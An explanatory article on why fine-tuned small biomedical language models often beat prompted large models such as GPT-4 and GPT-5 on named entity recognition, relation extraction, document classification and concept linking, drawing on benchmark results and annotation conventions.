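# Why fine-tuned small language models can outperform prompted large ones on specialised biomedical tasks

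## The tasks, the models and the scores

Biomedical text mining uses software to turn medical and biological writing into structured data, such as which diseases a paper mentions, which drug caused which side effect, or which entry in a medical dictionary a phrase refers to. For several years researchers did this work mainly with language models of a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which they trained further on hand-labelled examples of a single task. General-purpose models are hundreds of times larger and need only a written instruction, but they do worse on many extraction tasks. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, an instruction and five solved examples and had it list the disease names in a standard set of abstracts. It scored 0.691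 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.909 for a system built on PubMedBERT, a model of about 110 million parameters. Yet GPT-5 correctly answered 95.6% of the questions in MedQA, a test drawn from the US medical licensing exam.

Fine-tuned small models do not always outperform prompted large ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), GPT-4o given one example scored 0.79 on a task where small fine-tuned models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. "Small" here means roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters.

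### Four tasks on one title

"Lidocaine-induced cardiac asystole" is a case report in PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature. Lidocaine is a local anaesthetic that doctors also inject to treat irregular heart rhythms, and asystole is the absence of a heartbeat. Human annotators labelled the report for a public dataset, BC5CDR, and their labels are visible in the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. These labels supply the expected output for three of the four tasks below. BC5CDR has no topic labels, so the expected output for the other task, document classification, is invented.

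| Task | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | The title | "Lidocaine": chemical; "cardiac asystole": disease |
| Relation extraction | The title, with both names marked | The chemical induced the disease |
| Document classification | Title and abstract, plus a list of topics | "Adverse drug effect" |
| Concept linking | "cardiac asystole", plus a medical vocabulary | D006323, Heart Arrest |

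In named entity recognition, a model finds each mention (a stretch of text that names a disease, chemical, gene or other entity) and labels its type. The mention's boundaries must also be correct, so "asystole" alone would count as wrong here because the annotators included "cardiac".

Relation extraction usually starts from entity mentions that somebody has already found. For each pair, the model picks a relation from a fixed list that includes "no relation". Medical knowledge may matter less here than expected. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) replaced the two names in each sentence with placeholders for their types before training their model. A title might then read "chemical-induced disease", and anyone who knows English could identify the relation.

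Document classification assigns one or more topics to a whole text. The comparisons mostly use two datasets. HoC has ten labels for the biological hallmarks of cancer, and LitCovid has seven topics for papers on COVID-19, such as treatment and diagnosis.

Concept linking (also called entity linking or normalisation) matches a mention to its entry in a reference vocabulary, a curated list of concepts with their names, synonyms and identifying codes. The task is hard because a mention and its entry may have no words in common, as with "Cardiac asystole" and "Heart Arrest". *Exploring the In-Context Learning Ability of Large Language Model* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2023) defines linking so that it does not include finding the mention. Many systems first retrieve a candidate list, the few vocabulary entries that look most similar to the mention, and then choose one entry from it. SapBERT, a small model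 trained on medical synonyms, is a common tool for the retrieval step.

### The vocabularies and the datasets

Four vocabularies matter most here. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges many medical vocabularies and, according to Wang and colleagues, contains over 4 million concepts. Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) is the much smaller list that librarians use to index PubMed. It grew from 28,000 concepts in 2016 to 32,000 in 2023, so a linking system trained on an old edition lacks the newer entries. The Human Phenotype Ontology covers the signs and symptoms of disease, especially rare genetic disease. Its identifier for tremor, for example, is HP:0001337. The Gene Ontology describes what gene products do, which biological processes they take part in and where in the cell they act.

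Three datasets recur in the evidence. The oldest is NCBI-Disease, whose annotators marked disease names in PubMed abstracts. According to *NCBI disease corpus* (2014), 88% of its disease concepts link to MeSH and the rest to OMIM, a catalogue of inherited conditions. BC5CDR adds chemicals and records which chemical caused which disease. Four professional MeSH indexers labelled the names, and curators from a toxicology database labelled the relations (Li, Sun and colleagues, *BioCreative V CDR task corpus*, 2016). Mohan and Li's *MedMentions* (2019) released a far broader dataset of the same name, whose annotators marked nearly every kind of biomedical concept and linked each mention to UMLS. The exact MedMentions counts below come from *En-ViMedNER* (2026), a translation of part of the dataset into Vietnamese.

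| Dataset | Abstracts | Mentions | Entity types | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 793 | 6,892 | Diseases | MeSH, OMIM |
| BC5CDR | 1,500 | 28,785 | Chemicals, diseases | MeSH |
| MedMentions | 4,392 | 352,496 | Nearly all UMLS types | UMLS |

BC5CDR limits how much a model can gain by memorising names from the training portion. Li and colleagues found that 718 of the 1,337 distinct disease mentions in its test portion occur nowhere else in the dataset. The mentions in MedMentions cover 34,724 concepts, about 1% of the 3 million in the edition of UMLS that Mohan and Li used, so training on its labels gives a model no examples of the rest.

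### How an encoder model answers

An encoder model turns text into vectors, which another component uses for labelling or matching. It does not generate text. The best-known encoder is BERT, and BioBERT and PubMedBERT are biomedical versions of it.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words stay whole. Rare ones break up: BioBERT splits "Immunoglobulin" into seven pieces (I, mm, uno, g, lo, bul, in). The network then computes a vector $h_i$ for each token $i$, and this vector depends on the words to both sides of it. For named entity recognition, researchers put one small output layer on top, which gives every token a probability for each permitted label $c$:

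$$p(y_i = c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h_i + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h_i + b_{c'})}$$

Here $x$ is the text, and the layer learns the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$. The usual labels are B for the beginning of a mention, I for the inside of one and O for everything outside. In the lidocaine title, "Lidocaine" should get B-chemical, "induced" O, "cardiac" B-disease and "asystole" I-disease. Two entity types thus need five labels. The standard BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers, so the whole layer has 3,845 parameters.

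The layer can only produce these five labels. It may label the wrong words, but it cannot misspell a disease, answer in a full sentence or name a drug that is absent from the text. Models for relation extraction and document classification have much the same design, except that the output layer works on a single vector for the whole input.

### How a generative model answers

A generative model, such as GPT or Llama, writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the input and on the tokens already written:

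$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A generative model can answer with any text, so the instruction has to specify a format and a separate program has to read the result. In a typical example from *SciRIFF* (2024), a collection of instructions over scientific papers, the input is an abstract on a fatal reaction to the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. The expected output is structured text with a list for each entity type: "carbamazepine" under chemicals, five entries including "myocarditis" and "death" under diseases, and empty lists for genes, species and the rest. These lists don't record where the names appear, so if a name occurs three times in the abstract, the scoring program has to work out which occurrences the model found.

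A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins, uses codes such as CPR:9 as its labels. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a GPT model answered "SUBSTRATE" where the expected label was CPR:9. The word may well describe the right relation, but a program that compares strings counts it as an error. In multiple-choice tests, the same researchers often found the chosen letter inside a paragraph of explanation, and they extracted it by hand so as not to penalise the model.

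### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Both kinds of model begin with pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT learned by predicting randomly hidden words, and generative models learn by predicting the next token. Lee and colleagues made BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words) and, in some versions, full articles. This exposes the model to a great deal of medical language without using any labels.

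Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model's weights on examples of a particular task or domain. Where each example is an input $x^i$ with a correct answer $y^i$, it searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the correct answers most probable:

$$\arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log p(y^i \mid x^i; \theta)$$

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. One version of BioBERT took 23 days to pretrain on eight graphics processors, but less than an hour to fine-tune for relation extraction on a single processor.

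Changing every weight of a model with billions of them takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A neural network stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

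The rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 contains matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, each with about 26 million weights. At rank 8, the correction to one of these matrices has 81,920 weights, or 0.3% as many. This restriction limits how much the model's behaviour can change, but a small change may be enough for a narrow task. Chen and colleagues tuned Llama 2 in this way.

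Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting the model gets only an instruction, and in few-shot prompting it also gets a few solved examples. These examples may be the same for every test item, or a program may pick the training examples most similar to each item. Chen and colleagues' prompts describe the task, the input and the required output, and add guidance such as label definitions.

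Comparisons between prompted and fine-tuned models rarely vary only one thing. On NCBI-Disease, a fine-tuned model learns from all 5,424 labelled training instances, while a five-shot prompt contains five. The models usually also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text.

### The scores

For named entity recognition, a true positive (TP) is a mention that the model found and the annotators marked, with the same boundaries and the same type. A false positive (FP) is a mention that only the model reported, and a false negative (FN) one that only the annotators marked. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, recall is the share of the annotators' mentions that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

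$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

This is exact-match F1, which can score a nearly correct answer lower than a missing one. If a model returns "Lidocaine" and "asystole" for the title above, "Lidocaine" is a true positive. "Asystole" is a false positive, and the missing "cardiac asystole" is a false negative, so leaving out one adjective produces two errors. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model had missed the disease altogether, F1 would have been 0.67.

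Researchers often report macro-F1 for relation extraction and document classification. This is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

Concept linking usually has one correct entry per mention, and the standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of $N$ mentions for which the system's first choice $\hat{c}_i$ is the annotators' concept $c_i$:

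$$\text{Acc@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = c_i]$$

Human annotators do not reach 1 on these scales either. Li and colleagues had two people label each BC5CDR article independently, then divided the number of annotations they shared by the total number of distinct annotations they made. This ratio, $J$, was 0.875 for diseases and 0.961 for chemicals. Since $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, these correspond to F1 scores of about 0.93 and 0.98. They are only a rough guide to the highest score a model could reach, because requiring matches to have the same identifier tends to lower agreement, while giving both annotators the same machine-made suggestions to start from tends to raise it.

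### Four meanings of "domain knowledge"

The usual explanation for the success of small biomedical models is that they have domain knowledge. The phrase covers at least four different things:

1. Medical facts, for example that lidocaine can stop the heart. MedQA tests these.
2. Terminological knowledge, meaning knowledge of which different expressions name the same concept. "Asystole", "cardiac standstill" and "heart arrest" all appear as names for cardiac arrest in the synonym list of *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (2025). The disease vocabulary behind *DNorm*, an early linking system, has 5.72 names per concept on average, and Chen and colleagues cite a count of 763 terms for long COVID.
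3. Recall of identifiers, such as D006323 for heart arrest. Nothing about the heart leads to that number. A cardiologist would have to look it up, and so would almost everyone else.
4. Annotation conventions, the rules by which a dataset's annotators decided what to mark, where a mention ends and which label it gets.

*An improved corpus of disease mentions in PubMed citations* (Islamaj Doğan and Lu, 2012) sets out the conventions of NCBI-Disease, many of which are hard to guess. Annotators skipped general terms such as "syndrome" and "disease" but kept "cancer" and "tumor". They marked "colorectal cancer" in "colorectal cancer families", although the phrase is about families. They counted "Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy", which names two diseases, as one mention. These choices are sensible, but another team could reasonably have made different ones. Even under shared rules, the BC5CDR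 annotators were unsure whether to mark all of "rosaceiform dermatitis" and link it to rosacea, or to mark only "dermatitis".

Sometimes the labels are wrong. The abstract of the lidocaine report describes a "profound depression of the activity" of the heart's natural pacemakers. BC5CDR marks this "depression" as a disease, with the MeSH code for depressive disorder. The report is in the training portion, so fine-tuning trains a model to repeat the mistake. If a test article had the same error, a physician who labelled it correctly would lose a point.

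Fine-tuning on labelled examples can teach a model biomedical facts, terminology and identifiers, as well as the annotation conventions of a particular dataset. Learning the conventions of NCBI-Disease, for example, teaches a model nothing about disease. A higher F1 is not enough to tell which of these four kinds of knowledge made the difference.

### The proposed explanations

Five explanations for the small models' lead are in circulation, and more than one may be true of the same task.

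- Domain knowledge: pretraining on biomedical papers, or training on medical synonyms, gives small models a command of facts and terminology that general models lack.
- Annotation conventions: thousands of labelled examples convey a dataset's rules, and an instruction with a handful of examples cannot.
- Output format: an encoder's output layer can only return valid labels, while a generative model may know the answer and write it in a form that the scoring program rejects.
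- Rare vocabulary: many names of diseases, chemicals and genes, and nearly all identifiers, occur too seldom in general text for a large model to have learned them well.
- Access to a dictionary: concept-linking systems search the reference vocabulary while they run, and a prompted model without such a search has to produce the identifier from memory.

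## Benchmarks of prompted and fine-tuned models on extraction and classification

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing four large models on 12 public datasets. *Nature Communications* published it in 2025, but the models date from 2023. They are the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and PMC-LLaMA, a model of the same size with extra pretraining on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. Six of the datasets test extraction or classification, and the other six test question answering, summarisation and rewriting for lay readers.

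Fine-tuned systems built on BERT and BART averaged 0.65 across all 12 datasets, and zero-shot GPT-4 averaged 0.46. BART, a model of BERT's generation that can also write text, produced the summaries and rewrites. These averages mean little in themselves because they mix F1, accuracy and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. On the six extraction and classification datasets alone, the gap was wider, with the fine-tuned systems at 0.86 and GPT-4 at 0.55.

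The table shows results for those six datasets and the two question-answering datasets. DDI2013 covers interactions between drugs, and PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about an abstract. Scores are exact-match F1 in the first two rows, macro-F1 in the middle rows, and accuracy in the last two.

| Dataset | Best earlier fine-tuned system | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five-shot | Llama 2, zero-shot | Llama 2, fine-tuned | PMC-LLaMA, fine-tuned |
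|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.394 | 0.915 | 0.906 |
| NCBI-Disease | 0.909 | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.221 | 0.868 | 0.835 |
| ChemProt | 0.734 | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.139 | 0.461 | 0.311 |
| DDI2013 | 0.792 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 0.131 | 0.622 | 0.570 |
| HoC | 0.888 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.129 | 0.696 | 0.422 |
| LitCovid | 0.892 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.383 | 0.573 | 0.427 |
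| MedQA | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.252 | 0.446 | 0.398 |
| PubMedQA | 0.734 | 0.628 | 0.758 | 0.552 | 0.804 | 0.768 |

Fine-tuned BART had the highest ROUGE-L on each of the four datasets left out, although two doctors who rated a sample of summaries found GPT-4's easier to read.

Most scores in the second column come from earlier papers. Chen and colleagues took the best result reported for each dataset before large models arrived and compared it with results from a single prompt template of their own. Some of the earlier systems are elaborate, and the one for NCBI-Disease also learned from a large set of automatically labelled examples. Comparing such systems with a single prompt could exaggerate the gap, but it makes little difference on NCBI-Disease. An ordinary fine-tuned BioBERT from Hugging Face scored 0.892 there, less than two points below the best system and about 30 points above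 GPT-4 prompted with zero or one example.

On MedQA, by contrast, GPT-4 outscored the small model, 0.72 to 0.42. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small model, because its developers had reported results on a version with four answer options and Chen and colleagues tested it on the version with five. That difference is unlikely to account for the 30-point gap. Scores were closer on PubMedQA, where GPT-4 needed five examples to pass the small model and fine-tuned Llama 2 beat both. Differences of a few points in such tables mean little, since another team measured 0.747 for zero-shot GPT-4 on MedQA.

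Llama 2 is the only model in the table with scores both before and after fine-tuning. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.87 on NCBI-Disease, but only from 0.25 to 0.45 on MedQA, despite 10,178 training questions. Fine-tuned Llama 2 scores 29 points higher than zero-shot GPT-4 at finding disease names but 27 points lower at answering medical questions. A model can evidently mark disease names nearly as well as the best systems without knowing much medicine.

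Fine-tuning closed about 94% of the gap between zero-shot Llama 2 and the best earlier system on both named entity recognition datasets, but only 54% on ChemProt and 37% on LitCovid. Even with LitCovid's 24,960 labelled training articles, fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 0.57, no better than GPT-4 given only an instruction, while a BioBERT system reached 0.89. Labels alone therefore don't guarantee a good result. The shortfall could come from the low-rank tuning, the need to write the labels out as text, or something else about the larger model.

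After the same fine-tuning, PMC-LLaMA did worse than Llama 2 in every row. If biomedical pretraining were the main source of the small models' lead, PMC-LLaMA should have done better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that pretraining, because PMC-LLaMA seems to have started from the original LLaMA, which is older and weaker than Llama 2. Still, pretraining on millions of biomedical papers did not make up for the older starting point.

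Chen and colleagues also tried using the training items most similar to each test item as prompt examples. On LitCovid, this raised GPT-4's score from 0.59 with one fixed example to 0.65 with one similar article and 0.71 with five. A labelled similar article shows how the annotators used the topics, which is hard to convey in an instruction. Using similar examples did not improve named entity recognition.

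### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Hou and colleagues repeated the tests on ten of the 12 datasets with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and GPT-5. They kept the same prompt templates and data splits and reused the published scores of the fine-tuned systems, so the two studies' results can be compared. All GPT scores in this table are five-shot.

| Dataset | Best earlier fine-tuned system | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Share of the gap closed |
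|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.874 | 50% |
| NCBI-Disease | 0.909 | 0.639 | 0.691 | 19% |
| ChemProt | 0.734 | 0.376 | 0.616 | 67% |
| HoC | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.770 | 34% |
| LitCovid | 0.892 | 0.608 | 0.661 | 19% |

GPT-5 did slightly better on chemicals without any examples, at 0.886.

GPT-5 scored 0.956 on MedQA, where GPT-4's best score was 0.765, and 0.548 on MedXpertQA, a harder set of specialist questions, where GPT-4o scored 0.260. It gained only five points on disease names, where it should have made a large gain if a lack of medical knowledge had been holding GPT-4 back. It improved more on chemical names, which leave annotators less to decide. The two people who labelled each BC5CDR article agreed much more often about chemicals than about diseases. The gap with fine-tuned models has therefore shrunk faster where the right answer depends less on a particular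 team's choices, though two datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

DDI2013 is an exception. GPT-4 scored 0.328 on it with five examples, and GPT-4o scored 0.787, nearly matching the fine-tuned system's 0.792. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. A 46-point rise from one model to the next, followed by a fall, is hard to explain by differences in drug knowledge. Hou and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's label scheme and to how closely each model follows the prompt. Memorisation is also possible, because the dataset has been public since 2013 and OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

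Hou and colleagues report five-shot averages over the ten datasets of 0.455 for GPT-4 and 0.502 for GPT-5, but the GPT-4 average seems to include a copying error. They list GPT-4's score on one text simplification dataset as 0.486. Chen and colleagues reported 0.241 for that dataset, and 0.486 as GPT-4's average over all 12 datasets in their paper. With the original score, GPT-4's average over the ten datasets is 0.431, so GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than Hou and colleagues' paper suggests.

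### A corpus with new labels

When a benchmark uses an old public dataset, a large model may have already seen the answers, and the fine-tuned systems may owe their scores to a decade of work on the same test. *PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by labelling a new corpus of 317 PubMed abstracts on prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders that includes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). The annotators marked 15 broad types of entity, divided into 31 finer ones, including symptoms, brain regions, scan types and survival times.

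The researchers fine-tuned several encoders on 247 abstracts and tested them on the other 70. They gave the large models an instruction and the list of types, without solved examples. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from early 2026, and Gemma-4-31B is an open-weight Google model of 31 billion parameters from the same year. These are the results for the broad types, leaving out mentions that overlap or have gaps in them:

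| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-4-31B, zero-shot | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 0.725 | 0.588 | 0.649 |

The large models did worse mainly because their recall was lower. With the 31 finer types, Gemma's precision was about a point higher than PubMedBERT's (0.801 to 0.789), but its recall was 20 points lower. Most of what Gemma marked was right by the annotators' standard, but it missed much of what they had marked.

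The prompt may explain some of this. The published GPT-5.4 prompt ends with the rule "If uncertain, omit the span instead of guessing." A model that follows this rule trades recall for precision, and fine-tuned PubMedBERT had no such instruction. The scoring program had the opposite effect, because when a large model listed a phrase once, the program credited it with every occurrence of that phrase in the abstract. Neither effect has been measured.

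The scores for individual types suggest another cause, which is that the annotation guidelines define some types in unexpected ways. They count "died" and "death" as complications, a rule the annotators adopted only after their first round. The training abstracts contain 78 complications in 18 different wordings. PubMedBERT scored 0.83 on this type, GPT-5.4 0.27 and Gemma zero. The "blood biomarker test" type includes mentions of CSF, the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, when the writer means a test of it. PubMedBERT scored 0.81 on this type and the large models 0.23 and 0.12. A neurologist who hadn't read the guidelines would probably miss many of these mentions too.

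When a label means what its name suggests, the large models often did as well as the fine-tuned ones or better. GPT-5.4 found every mention of fatal familial insomnia with no false positives, and Gemma beat PubMedBERT on familial CJD (0.78 to 0.33) and on genetic tests (0.71 to 0.67). Some of these types have only a handful of test mentions, so their individual scores are unreliable.

Two annotators labelled the 70 test abstracts independently before settling their differences, and their agreement was an F1 of 0.818. PubMedBERT scored 0.816, so it matched the final labels about as closely as the annotators matched each other. The two figures don't cover exactly the same mentions, but their closeness suggests that models had little left to gain on ordinary mentions. However, no system scored above 0.14 on overlapping and interrupted mentions.

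Earlier in the same project, Dao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to screen thousands of abstracts for relevance, with a written definition of what counted. On the 1,383 abstracts that people also checked, its decisions matched theirs 90.6% of the time, and it missed only 17 of 772 relevant abstracts. Because the model sorted the abstracts well, poor comprehension of prion research seems an unlikely reason for its missing 41% of the mentions.

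### Relation extraction, where the order can reverse

The most striking result in favour of large models comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*. It tests models on *SNPPhenA* (Bokharaeian, Diaz and colleagues, 2017), a corpus built from abstracts about SNPs, which are single-letter variations in DNA. Given a sentence, a SNP and a trait, a model must classify the sentence as reporting an association, reporting that there is none, or leaving the question open. OpenAI's o1, a December 2024 model that generates intermediate reasoning before answering, scored a macro-F1 of 0.89 with a one-example prompt. The best of the newly fine-tuned encoders, ModernBERT, scored 0.63.

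The encoder results are the weak part of this comparison. The same paper lists earlier fine-tuned encoders that scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the task, so o1's lead over the best of them is about one point. DeBERTa v3 scored 0.85 in those earlier results but 0.56 in the new experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. The 0.85 comes from *Fine-Tuning Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* by Creangă, Dinu and Gifu (2024), two of whom also worked on the later study. The earlier paper found that the tuning method matters a great deal on this task. DeBERTa scored 0.66 with the whole network tuned and 0.85 with only its last layer and the classifier tuned.

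The corpus is also small and imbalanced. According to Bokharaeian, Dehghani and Diaz (2023), in *Automatic extraction of ranked SNP-phenotype associations*, the training portion has 786 pairs of a SNP and a trait, from 270 abstracts. Of these, 623 are positive and only 77, or 10%, are neutral. In the test portion, the neutral share is 30% by their count and 45% by that of Creangă and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on the training portion therefore learns that neutral pairs are rarer than they are in the test, while a prompted model is not exposed to the misleading proportions. The imbalance made a large difference for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which scored 0.70 when prompted with a few examples, 0.72 when fine-tuned on the full training set, and 0.89 when fine-tuned on just 50 examples of each label.

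Large models win more clearly when the input is a whole abstract instead of a sentence. On abstracts, o1 scored 0.82 with five examples, while the best earlier encoder had scored 0.645. Almost every model did badly on the study's third task, which is to classify a reported association as weak, moderate or strong. The correct label depends heavily on where the annotators drew the lines between these categories. With one example, o1 scored 0.38, and fine-tuned ModernBERT scored 0.36. Only a fine-tuned large model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, reached 0.60.

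Another test from 2026 shows that the winner can depend on how scores are averaged. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) tested Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on BioREDirect, whose 400 test abstracts contain 6,036 relations among genes, diseases, chemicals and genetic variants. The prompts included descriptions of each relation type, taken from the annotation guidelines, and examples. Fine-tuned PubMedBERT won by 0.56 to 0.44 on micro-F1, which pools all relations so that common types dominate. The best prompted models won by 0.45 to 0.38 on macro-F1, which gives each type equal weight.

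The macro-F1 ranking depends on just 26 of the 6,036 test cases, 13 for each of two relation types, "conversion" and "comparison". PubMedBERT found none of the conversions, while Gemma-4-31B scored 0.69 on them and also did better on comparisons. Across the five more common types, PubMedBERT has the higher average, 0.59 to 0.52. The prompted models do have an advantage on relations that rarely occur in the training data, which could matter a lot to someone who needs those relations.

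Much of the micro-F1 gap, too, comes from a single label, "association", which annotators chose when they could not settle on anything more specific. It makes up 46% of the test relations. PubMedBERT scored 0.54 on it and Gemma no more than 0.29, because the prompted models kept choosing more specific relations, sometimes with good reason. One abstract states that an RNA called SNHG15 "was found to bind to miR-18a", and the annotators labelled the pair "association" although "bind" was available. A model that answers "bind" is marked wrong even though it read the sentence correctly. Mraz and colleagues therefore suspect that the true difference in ability is smaller than it appears from the scores. The guidelines' descriptions evidently did not make clear enough when annotators used the vague label, and thousands of labelled examples showed this better.

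In *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark of relations that hold only under stated conditions, the fine-tuned encoders again have a large lead. On its PubMed portion, PubMedBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.92. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, from December 2024, reached 0.65 with two examples, and the far larger Kimi K2, from 2025, only 0.53. Fine-tuned BERT without any biomedical pretraining scored 0.84 or 0.88, depending on the configuration. PubMedBERT's biomedical pretraining thus added between three and seven points, but even plain BERT was at least 19 points ahead of Llama.

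### What a gap of this kind can establish

A comparison of prompted GPT-5 with fine-tuned PubMedBERT varies both model size and method, so the gap between them could come from size, fine-tuning, or both. Adding a large model fine-tuned on the same labels would help separate these effects. Adding a small prompted model is impractical here because encoders like PubMedBERT can't follow written instructions.

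Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, used Japanese case reports with 113 types of entity and gave two BERT models and nine open-weight generative models the same 1,672 training sentences. Their main score is lenient about boundaries. It counts a mention as correct if the label is right and either the predicted or the annotated text contains the other.

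| Model | F1, lenient |
|---|---|
| Best zero-shot model (MedGemma-27B) | 0.337 |
| BERT models, fine-tuned | 0.836 and 0.841 |
| Generative model with 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.833 |
| Eight generative models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.882 to 0.914 |

On this corpus, the larger models outperformed the smaller ones when both had equal access to labels. Chen and colleagues may have found the opposite in 2023 because Llama 2 was a weaker model, or because they compared it with the best published systems instead of plain BERT.

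The limit on output length can also change the ranking. The test sentences are long and dense, with 35 marked mentions on average, and a generative model has to write out every one. When Han and colleagues capped the answers at 900 tokens, the fine-tuned generative models lost between 5 and 9 points, enough to put the weakest of the eight below both BERT models. An encoder labels the text in place, so an output limit doesn't affect it.

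The researchers also tested whether output format explained the low zero-shot scores by forcing the models to produce valid structured answers with only permitted labels. This changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine models. The other two write out their reasoning first, which the constraint disrupts. Badly formed answers therefore do not explain why the zero-shot scores were near 0.3, and neither do errors in marking boundaries, which the scoring treated leniently. As for domain knowledge, medical versions of the generative models had no consistent advantage over the general versions, and a BERT pretrained on Japanese Wikipedia did as well as one pretrained on clinical records.

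Benchmarks of this design show a gap between fine-tuned and prompted models. The gap was present with GPT-4 in 2023 and remained on newly labelled text with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 in 2026, though later models may have narrowed it. These benchmarks cannot isolate the cause because the two models differ in too many ways. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning holds size, architecture and pretraining text fixed, but it does not show what the model learned from the labels.

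## Comparisons on concept linking

Prompted large models also fall far behind on concept linking, but many of these comparisons give the small model a resource that the large one lacks. Tao and Liu (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Dual Biomedical Entity Linking*, list published accuracies for both kinds of model. On NCBI-Disease, a fine-tuned SapBERT with about 109 million parameters linked 92.3% of mentions correctly by searching the reference vocabulary. GPT-4 had no candidate list and linked 59.4% from memory. The 33-point gap could therefore reflect a difference in medical knowledge, or only SapBERT's access to the vocabulary. Most of the gap disappears when researchers give both models the vocabulary.

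### How an encoder links a mention

Suppose a medical note mentions a tremor, and the vocabulary is the Human Phenotype Ontology, where tremor has the code HP:0001337. An encoder-based system maps the word to the code in four steps.

1. Ahead of time, the encoder turns every name and synonym in the vocabulary into a vector, and the system stores each vector beside the code of its concept.
2. When the mention "tremor" arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too.
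3. The system computes the cosine similarity between this vector and every stored one.
4. It takes the most similar name, here "Tremor", and reads off the code stored beside it.

If $f$ is the encoder, $m$ the mention, and $(s_j, c_j)$ the $j$-th name in the vocabulary with its code, the answer is

$$\hat{c} = c_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \cos\big(f(m), f(s_j)\big)$$

The code is stored only in the lookup table, so the model never has to learn it. If the ontology's curators changed the code for tremor, someone would only have to update the table, not retrain the model. A generative model that answers from memory has to write out the digits, and one wrong digit gives a different concept or none. It can succeed only if the name and the code appeared together often enough in its training text. Researchers have also tested this dependence directly.

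A simple string search would work as well as the encoder for "tremor". The encoder is useful for names such as Plaquenil and HCQ, a brand name and an abbreviation for the drug hydroxychloroquine. The spelling of "Plaquenil" does not indicate that it is hydroxychloroquine, so the encoder has to learn this from another source.

### Training on synonyms

SapBERT learned such pairs from UMLS. In *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020) took 9.7 million English names from the vocabulary, including drug brand names, and formed 11.8 million pairs of names for the same concept. They then trained existing BERT models to give the two names in a pair similar vectors. Training took about five hours on four graphics processors and used no annotated text.

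Each training step compares 512 names with one another. Most comparisons are too easy to be useful, because the names of different concepts are already far apart. Liu and colleagues therefore look for triplets made up of a name $x_a$, a synonym $x_p$, and a name $x_n$ of some other concept. They keep a triplet only if the wrong name is closer to $x_a$ than the synonym is, by at least a margin $\lambda$ of 0.2:

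$$\lVert f(x_a)-f(x_p)\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \lVert f(x_a)-f(x_n)\rVert_2 + \lambda$$

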